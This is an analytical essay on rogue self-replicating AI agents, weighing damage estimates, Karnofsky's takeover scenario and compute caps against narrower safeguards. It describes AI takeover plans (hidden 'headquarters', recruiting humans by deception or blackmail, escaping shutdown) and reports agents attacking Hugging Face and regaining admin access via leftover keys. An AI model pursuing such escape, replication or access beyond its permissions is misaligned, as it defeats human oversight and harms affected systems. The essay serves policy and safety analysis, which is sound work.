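The usual benchmark for a cyber disaster is NotPetya, which Russian military intelligence released against Ukraine in June 2017. It entered through Ukrainian tax software and spread through the networks of international companies with offices there. It looked like ransomware, but its makers kept no record of the keys to unlock the data, so paying the ransom was useless. The attack brought the shipping company Maersk to a halt and left the drug company Merck unable to supply some vaccines.

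NotPetya's cost is less certain than the familiar figure of $10 billion suggests. *Cyberattacks and Supply Chain Disruptions* (Liberty Street Economics, Federal Reserve Bank of New York, 2021) repeats that figure as an estimate, but the White House's public statement put the damage only at "billions of dollars" (Insurance Journal, 2018). *Pirates without Borders* (Crosignani, Macchiavelli and Silva, 2020) lists losses at eight large companies that total about $1.8 billion. It estimates that those companies' customers lost another $7.3 billion, and calls this conservative. But the study's first version put the customers' losses at $15 billion (Roland, *Biggest cyberattack ever caused $15 billion loss to customers*, 2020).

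None of the eight companies was Ukrainian. The security company ESET said 80% of the damage was in Ukraine, according to Axios' *White House confirms NotPetya malware was Russian military operation* (2018). If $9 billion were the remaining fifth, the total would be $45 billion, a large part of Ukraine's annual output. ESET's 80% is therefore probably a share of infected machines rather than of financial losses. A total of around $10 billion is plausible, but it could easily be wrong by a factor of two.

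In July 2024, a faulty update that the security company CrowdStrike sent to its customers did damage on a similar scale without copying itself. It crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, by Microsoft's estimate, grounding flights and disrupting hospitals, banks and government offices. Gulf News took the disruption as a sign of how many services depend on a few providers. The insurance firm Parametrix estimated that the largest American companies had direct losses of about $5.4 billion. CrowdStrike withdrew the update within hours, but staff had to repair many machines by hand.

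To do as much damage, rogue agents would have to reach many important machines at about the same time, probably through a shared supplier, and disable them faster than people could restore them. Agents that can replicate wouldn't necessarily do this, because an agent running on hijacked computers needs them to keep working. NotPetya's makers could destroy machines because they didn't need them afterwards. Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute likewise told Gulf News that an AI might have no clear motive to hack a hospital, but that a person seeking a ransom or political advantage would.

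Severe damage could also happen by accident. NotPetya spread beyond Ukraine unintentionally, and OpenAI's agents knocked out one of the company's own servers with heavy traffic. Jack Nelson, security chief at the software company Ivanti, told Sabin that a swarm "does not need to be perfect to be dangerous", because thousands of passable decisions made at machine speed could be disruptive enough.

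Amodei warns of hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, far more than these precedents caused. At $10 billion each, it would take 20 attacks the size of NotPetya to reach $200 billion. *A Single Extreme Cyberattack Could Cost the U.S. More than Hurricane Katrina* (Shen, 2017) describes a scenario modeled by the insurance market Lloyd's of London and the analysis firm Cyence, in which an extreme attack costs the United States as much as $121.4 billion. Amodei's figure exceeds even this modeled loss.

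A persistent population could reach such totals through repeated attacks, since one on the scale of NotPetya every month would cost $120 billion a year. Ordinary worms rarely last long enough to do this. Guan and colleagues point out that patching can halt a worm like WannaCry because its method of attack is fixed, whereas their own worm worked out a new attack for each machine. But victims adapt too. Crosignani and colleagues found that NotPetya's indirect victims borrowed enough to maintain investment and employment, and that many later found other suppliers. The losses did not spread measurably to those firms' own customers. However, the banks that lent the money had escaped the attack, and the outcome could have been much worse if they had not, according to Liberty Street Economics.

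One reader of Segerie's essay imagined damage on the scale of a major solar flare, with banks failing and nobody able to trust encryption or any connected device. He thought this far more plausible than extinction, and he didn't think it would lead to a loss of control unless robots were also widespread. People might still be able to rebuild after a disaster of that size. After the NotPetya cyberattack in 2017, Maersk reinstalled 4,000 servers and 45,000 computers in ten days. Its shipping volume fell by only 20% in the meantime because staff handled the remaining shipments by hand.

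### Karnofsky's argument from numbers

Greg Notch, chief technology officer of the security company Expel, complained to Sabin that people who predict malicious swarms don't have to show how they get "from the concept to reality". Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, had tried to show this in 2022 in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, a post on his blog Cold Takes. By "defeat" he means that AI could kill, enslave or forcibly contain everyone. He asks whether AI systems would succeed if they worked together to do this, and leaves aside why they would try.

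Earlier writers had mostly imagined a superintelligent AI that invents new weapons or manipulates people with ease. Karnofsky argues that AI no more capable than a skilled human could also win if there were enough of it. His reasoning starts from the fact that training a model takes far more computing than running it. He assumes that the first model able to do any job a person can do remotely takes 10³⁰ FLOP to train, and that each copy takes 10¹⁴ FLOP a second to run:

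10³⁰ / 10¹⁴ = 10¹⁶ seconds, or about 317 million years

Karnofsky gives a simplified example, not a forecast, based on a model that arrives around 2036. With as much computing as it used to train the model, the developer could run about 300 million copies for a year each, equal to about 6% of the world's working-age population. The copies could then earn money to rent more hardware and find ways to run more copies on the hardware they had, until there were billions.

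People could still switch off the computers, so the AI systems would need somewhere safe from shutdown, which Karnofsky calls an "AI headquarters". They could use deception, blackmail or sincere promises of good treatment later to recruit human allies, who would rent servers and buy property in their own names. At the headquarters, the AI systems could make money, develop weapons, build robots and hack other people's equipment. By the time anyone understood the danger, the headquarters might be too well defended to attack.

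### Testing the links

The 300 million copies run on the developer's computers, not on hardware an escaped agent could get. Running that many copies would take about 79 million data-centre chips, at 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second per chip. A rogue population that stole or rented that many chips would almost certainly be noticed.

The table combines the 2026 botnet figures with earlier estimates of what rogue agents could run, to show how far behind a laboratory the agents would start today. The third row uses Wijk's assumption that 160 chips can serve about 300 agents running a leading model.

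| Computers | Copies at once | Model |
|---|---|---|
| Three million hijacked devices, if 15 could do the work of 15 TV boxes | About 200,000 | 26 billion parameters, at 0.39 tokens a second |
| Single chips rented with 1% of the internet-crime losses reported to the FBI for 2024 | About 9,500 | 27 billion parameters |
| One thousand stolen data-centre chips | About 1,900 | A leading model |
| Computers OpenAI used for one mathematics problem in 2026 | About 10,000 | OpenAI's own |

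The botnets could host the most copies, but the copies would be so slow that together they would write only 78,000 tokens a second. Many of the hijacked cameras and routers would also be too weak to run any part of a model. If each of OpenAI's 10,000 agents wrote 50 tokens a second, as in Wijk's example, they would produce more than six times the botnets' output, probably of much better quality. The mathematics problem was just one project, so OpenAI's total output must be far larger. Rogue agents could narrow the gap by taking over data centres, but The Korea Times reports that Anthropic's experiments did not show them doing so.

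Karnofsky also considers a world in which people deliberately run very little human-level AI. An escaped agent would then find plenty of unused computing for sale, which the researcher Carl Shulman compared to "dry tinder everywhere". The agent could make a few copies of itself, recruit allies and have them rent servers, perhaps under cover of a trading firm. This case is closer to rogue replication than the one with 300 million copies, but it requires that the agent can earn large sums and that nobody looks closely at who is renting so much hardware.

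Larger numbers may also add less power than a comparison with human populations suggests. In Crawley and Tanaka's worked example, 16 agents working together succeed 10% of the time. By the same formula, 16 million agents would succeed only about 45% of the time. The second figure extrapolates far beyond the data and applies only to agents attempting one task together. A large population could instead divide up thousands of different tasks, as human economies do, and larger numbers would then help much more.

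The argument that money would make rogue AIs dangerous is weaker than it first appears. Karnofsky expects human-level copies to earn as much as well-paid professionals, for instance by trading on financial markets. But if companies can run the same model, they will compete for the same profits with more hardware and no need to hide. Wealth also doesn't bring control by itself, since drug cartels earn billions and corrupt officials, but few have replaced a government.

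Finding human helpers would probably be the easiest step. Criminals already persuade people to open bank accounts and forward money without knowing whom they are working for, and an agent could do the same by email. A few helpers would be enough to rent servers, though each additional one might expose the agent. To take control of a country, however, the agent would have to win over or defeat its soldiers, police and officials.

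Agents that cut off a city's electricity could cause many deaths, but people would remain in control as long as engineers could restore the supply and soldiers obeyed human commanders. To take control for good, AI would need to operate robots, weapons or factories, or have people do so on its behalf. Karnofsky expects companies and armies to eventually put much of this equipment under AI control themselves, but a rogue agent would have to break into it.

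The last link is ability, and it affects all the others. An agent well below the best human experts would make mistakes that investigators could exploit, even if it had thousands of copies. One that matched or exceeded those experts at hacking, persuasion, planning and weapons research would find it much easier to earn money, recruit allies and avoid detection. A system able to complete one step might well complete the rest, so multiplying separate probabilities for each link could understate the danger. No agent has shown that range of abilities outside a laboratory, and an agent doesn't gain any of them by copying itself.

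A permanent loss of control would therefore require agents nearly as capable as the best humans across many fields, with large resources and reliable ways to act in the physical world. They would also have to work together towards a goal that conflicts with human control. Karnofsky assumes such cooperation to examine its consequences, so his argument is not evidence that it would happen.

### Models that people run on purpose

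Companies and governments may give misaligned models much of what a rogue agent would have to steal. Amodei assumes this in *The Adolescence of Technology*, which contains his recent version of the argument from numbers. According to Quartz, he repeatedly uses the phrase "country of geniuses in a datacenter" for millions of coordinated AI systems more capable than Nobel laureates. Those systems would run on chips owned by a company.

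Richard Ngo's view that deployed models are more worrying than escaped ones is therefore persuasive. An escaped agent has to guess or steal passwords, but a model that a company uses to maintain its software already has them. A model that helps design its successor could try to pass on its own goals, and one that advises officials could influence their decisions without breaking any rule. People also act on the advice of models they trust, but would try to shut down a known rogue agent. In Karnofsky's main scenario, too, people create most of the AI population because it is profitable. The AI systems behave well while their numbers and influence grow, and turn on people only when they can win.

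The attack on Hugging Face fits this view, since the agents ran on OpenAI's computers throughout. Amodei, quoted in Tom's Guide's *Anthropic CEO just issued his biggest AI warning yet*, accepts that the attack hurt no one and did "minimal" economic damage. He worries that a more capable but equally misaligned swarm could have done catastrophic damage. Such a swarm could do that damage from inside a company, before any copy escaped.

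The best reply is that people can switch off a model they run themselves, but once a copy is running elsewhere, they can shut down every authorised copy and still face the same model. The AI systems Karnofsky describes need a headquarters for this reason. Outside copies could also help the models still inside the laboratories by holding money and stolen weights, recruiting employees, and doing research that no company is monitoring. The inside models could in turn send out better weights, so that the outside population no longer fell behind the laboratories.

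In July, agents at OpenAI regained administrator access using keys that earlier agents had left behind. This is a small precedent for agents helping each other, though the earlier ones may not have intended to help. But all these agents were working on OpenAI's systems. Agents from different developers, or a fraud bot and a model that does AI research, might share no goal and could gain more by exposing each other than by cooperating.

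The off switch is also less reliable than the reply assumes. OpenAI could have stopped its agents at any time in July, but it did not know they were attacking Hugging Face. A government that relied on a model to run its payments or air defences might know about a problem and still hesitate to switch the model off. In both cases, people could lose control of a model that never left its owner's computers.

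How much an escape adds to the danger depends mainly on which model escapes. A small open-weight model running on hijacked TV boxes would add little to what a misaligned model inside a laboratory could do, since the inside model would already have better hardware and access. An escaped copy of the laboratory's own leading model would be far more dangerous, especially if it got out before anyone discovered the misalignment. People would then have to fight it while switching off the models they had been counting on for defence.

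## Whether a training-compute cap is the right remedy

A cap on training compute would stop people from training the most capable models, so it would act before there were any rogue agents to catch. The people who have drafted such caps want to prevent superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks, and rogue replication plays little or no part in their reasoning. Their caps could still work against rogue replication, but that depends heavily on where the limit is set.

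### What the drafts would forbid

The idea of a compute cap goes back at least to 2023, when Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil recommended in *Taking control* that governments ban training above 10²⁴ FLOP everywhere except in one secure multinational laboratory. A regulator would review any other project above a lower "danger threshold". The main provision of their draft treaty, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap*, would ban developing AI with more than an agreed amount of compute.

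The most detailed draft treaty is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a US nonprofit that expects superintelligence built with present methods to end in catastrophe. It would ban any training run above 10²⁴ FLOP. Developers would have to declare runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP in advance, get approval from both American and Chinese inspectors, and use only methods on an approved list. Existing models would stay legal, but nobody could train them further with more than 10²³ FLOP. The treaty would also prohibit research into better ways of training general AI.

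Scher and colleagues write that misalignment and AI takeover are the main reasons for the halt. Their risk overview also covers economic disruption, war, misuse by criminals and oppression by governments, but it doesn't mention self-replicating agents. They add that a halt would reduce many other risks, so people could support it without sharing their main worry. MIRI's *Summary* (May 2026) again gives superintelligence as the reason.

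MIRI's researchers would rather limit what models can do, but nobody can reliably predict that before training. Inspectors can estimate a training run's FLOP in advance, but they learn what the model can do only afterwards, when it might be too late. In *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement*, the researchers admit that nobody knows how many FLOP it would take to train a superintelligence. They compare this to driving through fog towards a cliff, so they chose a limit well below the compute used to train the largest models of 2025.

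Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute would allow much more compute. His essay *Keep the Future Human* (2023, revised 2025) gives example limits of 10²⁷ FLOP for training, a thousand times MIRI's limit, and 10²⁰ FLOP a second for running a model. He proposes an international agency, modelled on the one that inspects nuclear facilities, that could lower the limits as methods improve or raise them if developers could guarantee safety. The essay introduces these limits under the heading "How to not build superintelligence", so his reason is the same as MIRI's.

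Aguirre's second limit is unusual because it restricts running models as well as training them, but it still would not constrain rogue agents. A 27-billion-parameter model that writes 50 tokens a second needs about 2.7 × 10¹² FLOP a second, so 37 million copies could run together before they reached the limit.

*A Narrow Path*, a 2024 plan from the campaign group ControlAI, comes closer to naming rogue agents. Its aim is also to prevent superintelligence, for at least 20 years, but one of its four safety conditions is that nobody should have AI that can break out of its environment. The blogger starship006 (2024) considered the conditions fairly costly and thought the policies needed to meet them would be unpopular.

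Two proposals from the summer of 2026 focus on how governments could check on one another. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* describes a deal in which the United States and China put their AI chips in sites that the other side can audit. The United States could then be confident that at least 98.5% of China's chips were in such sites, and that China was not secretly training dangerous AI. In the statement *Pacing the Frontier*, about 1,300 employees of AI companies ask the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for slowing automated AI research. The statement, which Clark reprints in full, sets no cap and doesn't mention replication.

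*Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) gives replication as an example of an ability that could trigger a halt. This is an argument for imposing a cap when a warning sign appears. None of these texts argues that rogue agents would do enough harm to justify a standing cap.

### The compute behind a small replicator

The smallest model in Palisade's experiment to break into a machine and install itself there was Qwen3.6-27B, with 27 billion parameters. Air and colleagues give no figure for the amount of text in its training. Its developer, Alibaba, reported about 36 trillion tokens for the earlier Qwen3 series. With that number as a stand-in, the rule of thumb gives

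6 × 2.7 × 10¹⁰ × 3.6 × 10¹³ ≈ 5.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP

The token count is a guess, and the formula leaves out the compute used to generate attempts in trial-and-error training. But the model's training compute would fall below 10²⁴ FLOP only if it had been trained on fewer than about 6.2 trillion tokens, which is unlikely for a model of its generation.

The model with the fewest parameters did not necessarily take the least compute. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, which installed itself in 4 of 31 runs, has 35 billion parameters but uses only about 3 billion of them for each token, and the rule counts only those. On the same 36 trillion tokens, it would have taken

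6 × 3 × 10⁹ × 3.6 × 10¹³ ≈ 6.5 × 10²³ FLOP

That is a ninth of the other model's total and below the 10²⁴ threshold of MIRI's ban. Later rounds of training may have added to it, but they would have had to increase it by more than half to reach that threshold.

Two government thresholds are further points of comparison for a cap, although neither bans training above it. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) gives the threshold in the EU's AI Act as 10²⁵ FLOP and the one in a US executive order as 10²⁶. The Act presumes that general-purpose models above its threshold pose a systemic risk. The order required developers to report larger runs, but President Trump revoked it in 2025.

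| Limit | FLOP | What happens above it | Qwen3.6-27B (about 5.8 × 10²⁴) | Qwen3.6-35B-A3B (about 6.5 × 10²³) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | 10²⁴ | Ban | Nearly six times over | Under, but needs approval |
| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ | Extra duties | Under | Under |
| US executive order (revoked) | 10²⁶ | Reporting | Under | Under |
| *Keep the Future Human* | 10²⁷ | Ban | Under by a factor of about 170 | Under by a factor of about 1,500 |

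A cap at 10²⁴ FLOP would have prevented Qwen3.6-27B, but one at Aguirre's level would have been far too high to do so. Even the lower cap would have allowed Qwen3.6-35B-A3B unless inspectors had refused to approve it. Inspectors could refuse under MIRI's treaty, which lets them pause a run when they see worrying abilities, but they would then be judging the model by what it can do rather than by its training compute.

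A limit of 10²³ FLOP would have stopped both. MIRI estimates that a 10²⁴ FLOP run costs around a million dollars, so the lower limit would forbid training runs that cost as little as about $100,000, which many universities and small companies can afford.

### Models that a cap would not reach

All of these comparisons assume that the cap was in force before developers trained the models, but the weights of both Qwen models are already public. Scher and colleagues accept that governments can't stop people from using models whose weights are already out. They count between 50 and 100 models trained above 10²⁴ FLOP by mid-2025, many of them open.

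The treaty is meant to prevent large modifications to existing models, but its limit of 10²³ FLOP on further training leaves a lot of room. Someone could train Qwen3.6-27B on another 600 billion tokens within that limit, or on about 60 billion, using 10²² FLOP, without telling anyone. Teaching a model to operate servers or persist after errors would probably take far less. The treaty also doesn't restrict methods that leave the weights unchanged, such as better prompts, and the Toronto worm got much of its ability from such methods. According to Clark, the worm found weaknesses about 80% of the time, exploited about 53% of those, and copied itself in 88% of the cases where it got in, so it completed all three steps about 37% of the time.

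Scher and colleagues acknowledge that once a system exists that could cause a catastrophe just by running, governments have to control running as well as training. This makes it hard to defend their cap by pointing to today's replicators. If those models could already cause a catastrophe, a limit on training comes too late, and if they couldn't, they don't justify one. The argument has to rest on stronger replicators that nobody has trained yet.

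Better methods would gradually let developers train equally capable models with less compute. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed for a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year, and MIRI's later post suggests that the recent trend is much faster. At the threefold rate, developers could train a model as capable as Qwen3.6-27B with less than 10²⁴ FLOP after about 19 months. After just under six years, they could do it with less than 10²² FLOP, which would not be monitored.

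Researchers were already debating this weakness in 2024. Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler treated training compute as a first filter for picking out models that deserve closer scrutiny. According to *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), they saw 10²⁴ FLOP as the most cautious threshold but thought it might burden developers unnecessarily. Sara Hooker, whose paper MIRI cites on the limits of such thresholds, was more sceptical. She argued that the relationship between compute and risk is uncertain and keeps changing, partly because better data and methods can make a small model more capable than a large one.

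Events since then have mostly supported Hooker's doubts. Developers have made models more capable by letting them work longer on each problem, which a count of training FLOP doesn't include. Palisade tested two Qwen models with 35 billion parameters each, and only the newer one could install itself. Training compute is still a useful filter for the most capable models, because they take very large training runs. It is much less useful for catching small models that can replicate, because a filter for large models is meant to let small ones through.

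MIRI's answer is the ban on research, because a limit on FLOP stays effective if nobody develops better methods. One reader of *A Narrow Path* considered the lack of such a ban that plan's primary weakness, since monitoring large data centres does little to block improvements in algorithms. A reader of MIRI's post worried about an extreme case in which superintelligence needed only 10²⁰ FLOP, or a little over a day on one leading chip, which no inspector could prevent. A reply to a similar worry in *Introduction for and reactions to Plan A* is that sudden breakthroughs that work with far less compute have been rare. That is reassuring about superintelligence, but steady progress at the usual rate would be enough for small replicators.

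### What a cap would still achieve

Supporters of a cap can answer that it would keep future replicators weaker than they would otherwise be. An agent that succeeds in a third of its attempts against an undefended website is at most a nuisance. An agent that could break into well-run networks, earn money and evade investigators would be far more dangerous, and a cap could delay the development of such an agent.

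The length of the delay depends on how much progress comes from compute. Suppose developers use four times as much compute each year and their methods become three times as efficient, for a combined twelvefold gain. A cap that stopped only the growth in compute would leave the threefold gain from better methods, and a year's progress at the old rate would take about two years and three months. If a research ban also worked, progress might nearly stop.

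These figures apply to the largest models. A cap of 10²⁷ FLOP might not directly affect models small enough to run on hijacked hardware, because training them takes less compute than that. But small models often learn from the output of large ones, and a cap would keep those large models from improving. The accounting in Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human* strengthens this indirect effect by adding the large model's training compute to the small model's total. Nobody has measured how much of small models' replication ability comes from larger ones, so the size of the effect is unknown, but it is probably the best reason to think that a high cap would make any difference to rogue agents.

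Scher and colleagues think people may eventually be able to secure all critical computer infrastructure, but they expect a period in which AI can attack this infrastructure before AI has helped to secure it. A cap could keep stronger attackers from appearing during that period, giving defenders more time to repair weak systems.

The same cap would hold back the models that defenders use, so open-weight models could catch up with the best ones. Defenders would still have far more chips to run their models on, since a training cap doesn't limit use, and a flaw they fix usually stays fixed. More time would therefore probably help a bank or a large software company, but it would do little for a hospital that doesn't install the patches.

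The inspections used to enforce a compute cap might do more against rogue agents than the cap itself. Under MIRI's proposed treaty, every cluster more powerful than 16 H100s, a common data-centre chip, would have to be in a declared site where inspectors could check what the chips were doing. A rogue agent could hardly rent thousands of chips there unnoticed. But governments could monitor these sites without banning large training runs, and the inspections wouldn't cover an agent running on one or two chips elsewhere.

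### The price of a cap

MIRI's limit is below the compute used to train models near the leading edge in 2025, such as DeepSeek-V3 (about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP). People could keep using those models, and exemptions could cover fields such as medicine and self-driving cars, but people would have to do without better general models, possibly for decades. Scher and colleagues acknowledge this. They also acknowledge that the treaty would impose costs on industry and financial markets, give up the American lead in AI and risk exposing sensitive information to inspectors.

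A cap would threaten much larger economic interests than earlier bans did. In *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, MIRI's Aaron Scher says the market for CFCs, the chemicals that damaged the ozone layer, was worth around $10 billion when governments agreed to phase them out. The chip company Nvidia alone was worth $4 trillion on the stock market when he spoke. Sales and share values measure different things, so the comparison is loose, but opposition to a cap would clearly be much stronger.

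Enforcement would also have to cover nearly the whole world. Scher and colleagues estimate that if only the United States stopped, a Chinese company would catch up in around six months. Their proposed treaty would give each country 120 days to find its larger clusters and move them to declared sites, and would require approval for every transfer of AI chips. It would rely on intelligence agencies, informants and interviews with researchers to uncover secret projects.

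Smaller clusters of hidden chips are harder to find. Scher and colleagues think governments could easily find a data centre with 100,000 chips and probably one with 10,000, but they are unsure about 1,000 and expect difficulty below 100. MIRI concedes that its 16-chip limit probably can't be monitored reliably. By its figures, 16 H100s would need two years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP. They would need almost 16 months to train a model equivalent to Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, but a hidden cluster of 160 could do it in about seven weeks. A cap aimed at superintelligence can succeed if inspectors find the very large clusters, but one aimed at small replicators requires them to find the small clusters that are hardest to detect.

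Governments could build some of the enforcement into the hardware. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) discusses limiting chips' connections to other chips, which would make large training clusters inefficient. The paper calls this method relatively blunt and warns that it could disrupt unrelated work. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* lists limits on sales of personal computers and gaming chips among the possible measures. Small replicators could run on this hardware, so a cap strict enough to deal with them would intrude on many more people than one aimed only at data centres.

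A cap would also concentrate power. In MIRI's draft, the United States and China are the initial members of the governing council. Each has a veto, and either can refuse a training run in the monitored range. The head of the technical body can also change the FLOP limits without delay, for 30 days, if waiting would pose a security risk. Scher and colleagues reply that the present course is worse, because between one and ten people might end up in control of a superintelligence. That reply is reasonable for those who expect superintelligence soon, but it doesn't help someone who supports the cap because of rogue agents. They have to show that rogue agents would do enough harm to justify giving two governments so much authority.

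### Narrower measures

Several other measures would act on rogue agents more directly than a cap, and most would work regardless of how much compute went into the model. After its October experiments, Anthropic urged people to strengthen the security of systems such agents could spread to, according to The Straits Times. Many cheap connected devices have poor security, and even a partial improvement could have a large effect because growth depends on the difference between the rates at which copies are added and removed. For example, if a worm adds copies equal to 23% of its population each day and none are removed, the population doubles every three days. If owners remove 10% a day, it doubles in a little over five days. If better security also removed half the easy targets and so halved the addition rate, doubling would take about 45 days. If it removed 60% of them, the population would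 shrink.

This measure works slowly. Makers can ship new devices with unique passwords and automatic updates, but old ones stay in use for years, as Conficker-infected computers did. The measure also does nothing about agents that rent their hardware.

Customer checks at cloud providers would deal with those. The agent in the earlier example saves $24 a day towards copies that cost $500 each. If checks forced it to buy a stolen identity for another $500 per copy, its addition rate would fall from 4.8% to 2.4% a day. With an average lifespan of 30 days, its population would halve in about 74 days instead of doubling in 47. The checks would inconvenience honest customers and reduce their privacy, but they would be a far smaller burden than a halt to large training runs.

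Rules for releasing open weights are the closest substitute for a cap. MIRI prefers to limit training compute because testing a finished model might be too late. That concern is serious for a superintelligence that could escape from its developer, but a small replicator poses little danger while its weights stay on a secure computer. Its developer has time to test it and could keep the weights private if it replicated too well. A release rule would have applied to both Qwen models, including the one trained with less compute than MIRI's cap.

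Testers would also have to try the model with fine-tuning and better software, and even then they might underestimate what it can do. The rule would have to be international, so it would need China's agreement as much as a cap would. Chinese companies developed the Qwen models and GLM-5.2, which makes that agreement especially important. Compliance would be easier to check than with a cap, though, because anyone can see when weights are published.

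Withholding weights also has a drawback, because researchers and small companies rely on open models, as Hugging Face did when it investigated the July attack. One compromise would be to give vetted users access to models that are too risky for general release. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* proposes tiered access of this kind, arguing that existing thresholds set duties for developers but largely don't specify who may obtain a capable model.

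Crawley and Tanaka propose "population pacing" to address large escapes from laboratories. A company would test gradually larger groups of agents and keep each deployment below the estimated critical size. They present this as a complement to Amodei's proposal to pace capabilities. They also cite a study in which success at reproducing software kept rising as the number of agents grew to 1,024, so tests of that size are feasible for at least some tasks.

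Unlike a training cap, population pacing would limit how many agents a company runs together. Companies would lose some of the work that very large groups can do, and the tests are expensive. The calculated threshold would also be uncertain at first, so companies would have to stay well below it. Like better sandboxes, pacing wouldn't affect someone who downloads a model and releases it on purpose.

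### Counting only what the cap adds

These measures cover different routes, so governments could adopt all of them, and a cap should be judged only by how much it would reduce the remaining risk. Suppose, with invented numbers, that rogue replication has a 10% chance of doing grave harm over the next decade if governments do nothing, that the narrower measures together reduce this to 4%, and that adding a cap reduces it to 3%. The cap's benefit against rogue replication would then be one percentage point.

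Ignoring the alternatives would overstate the cap's benefit. In this example, the cap removes a quarter of whatever risk is left by other measures. Without those measures, it would reduce the risk from 10% to 7.5%. That is a reduction of 2.5 percentage points, more than twice what the cap would add once the narrower measures were in place.

If a rogue AI would cause $200 billion in damage, lowering the probability of that by one percentage point is worth $2 billion on average. A 1% fall in Nvidia's value, at the $4 trillion Scher mentioned, would cost its shareholders $40 billion. Shareholders' losses aren't the same as losses to society, but a ban on all training runs that cost more than a million dollars would almost certainly cost far more than $2 billion.

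If the harm is a permanent loss of human control, reducing its probability by even one percentage point could justify nearly any economic cost. But only agents close to the best humans in many fields could cause that harm, and such agents would be dangerous inside a company as well as outside it. The case for the cap would then be mostly the one its proponents make about highly capable AI in general, with replication as one of several risks.

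The result also depends on whether governments carry out the narrower measures. If device makers delayed and major countries refused to restrict open weights, those measures might reduce the risk only to 8%. A cap that removed a quarter of the remaining risk would then lower it to 6%, a benefit of two percentage points instead of one. If the cap also slowed progress long enough for governments to finish the other measures, part of the benefit of those measures would be due to the cap. But governments that couldn't agree on customer checks or the release of weights would have even more trouble agreeing to inspect every large cluster of chips in the world.
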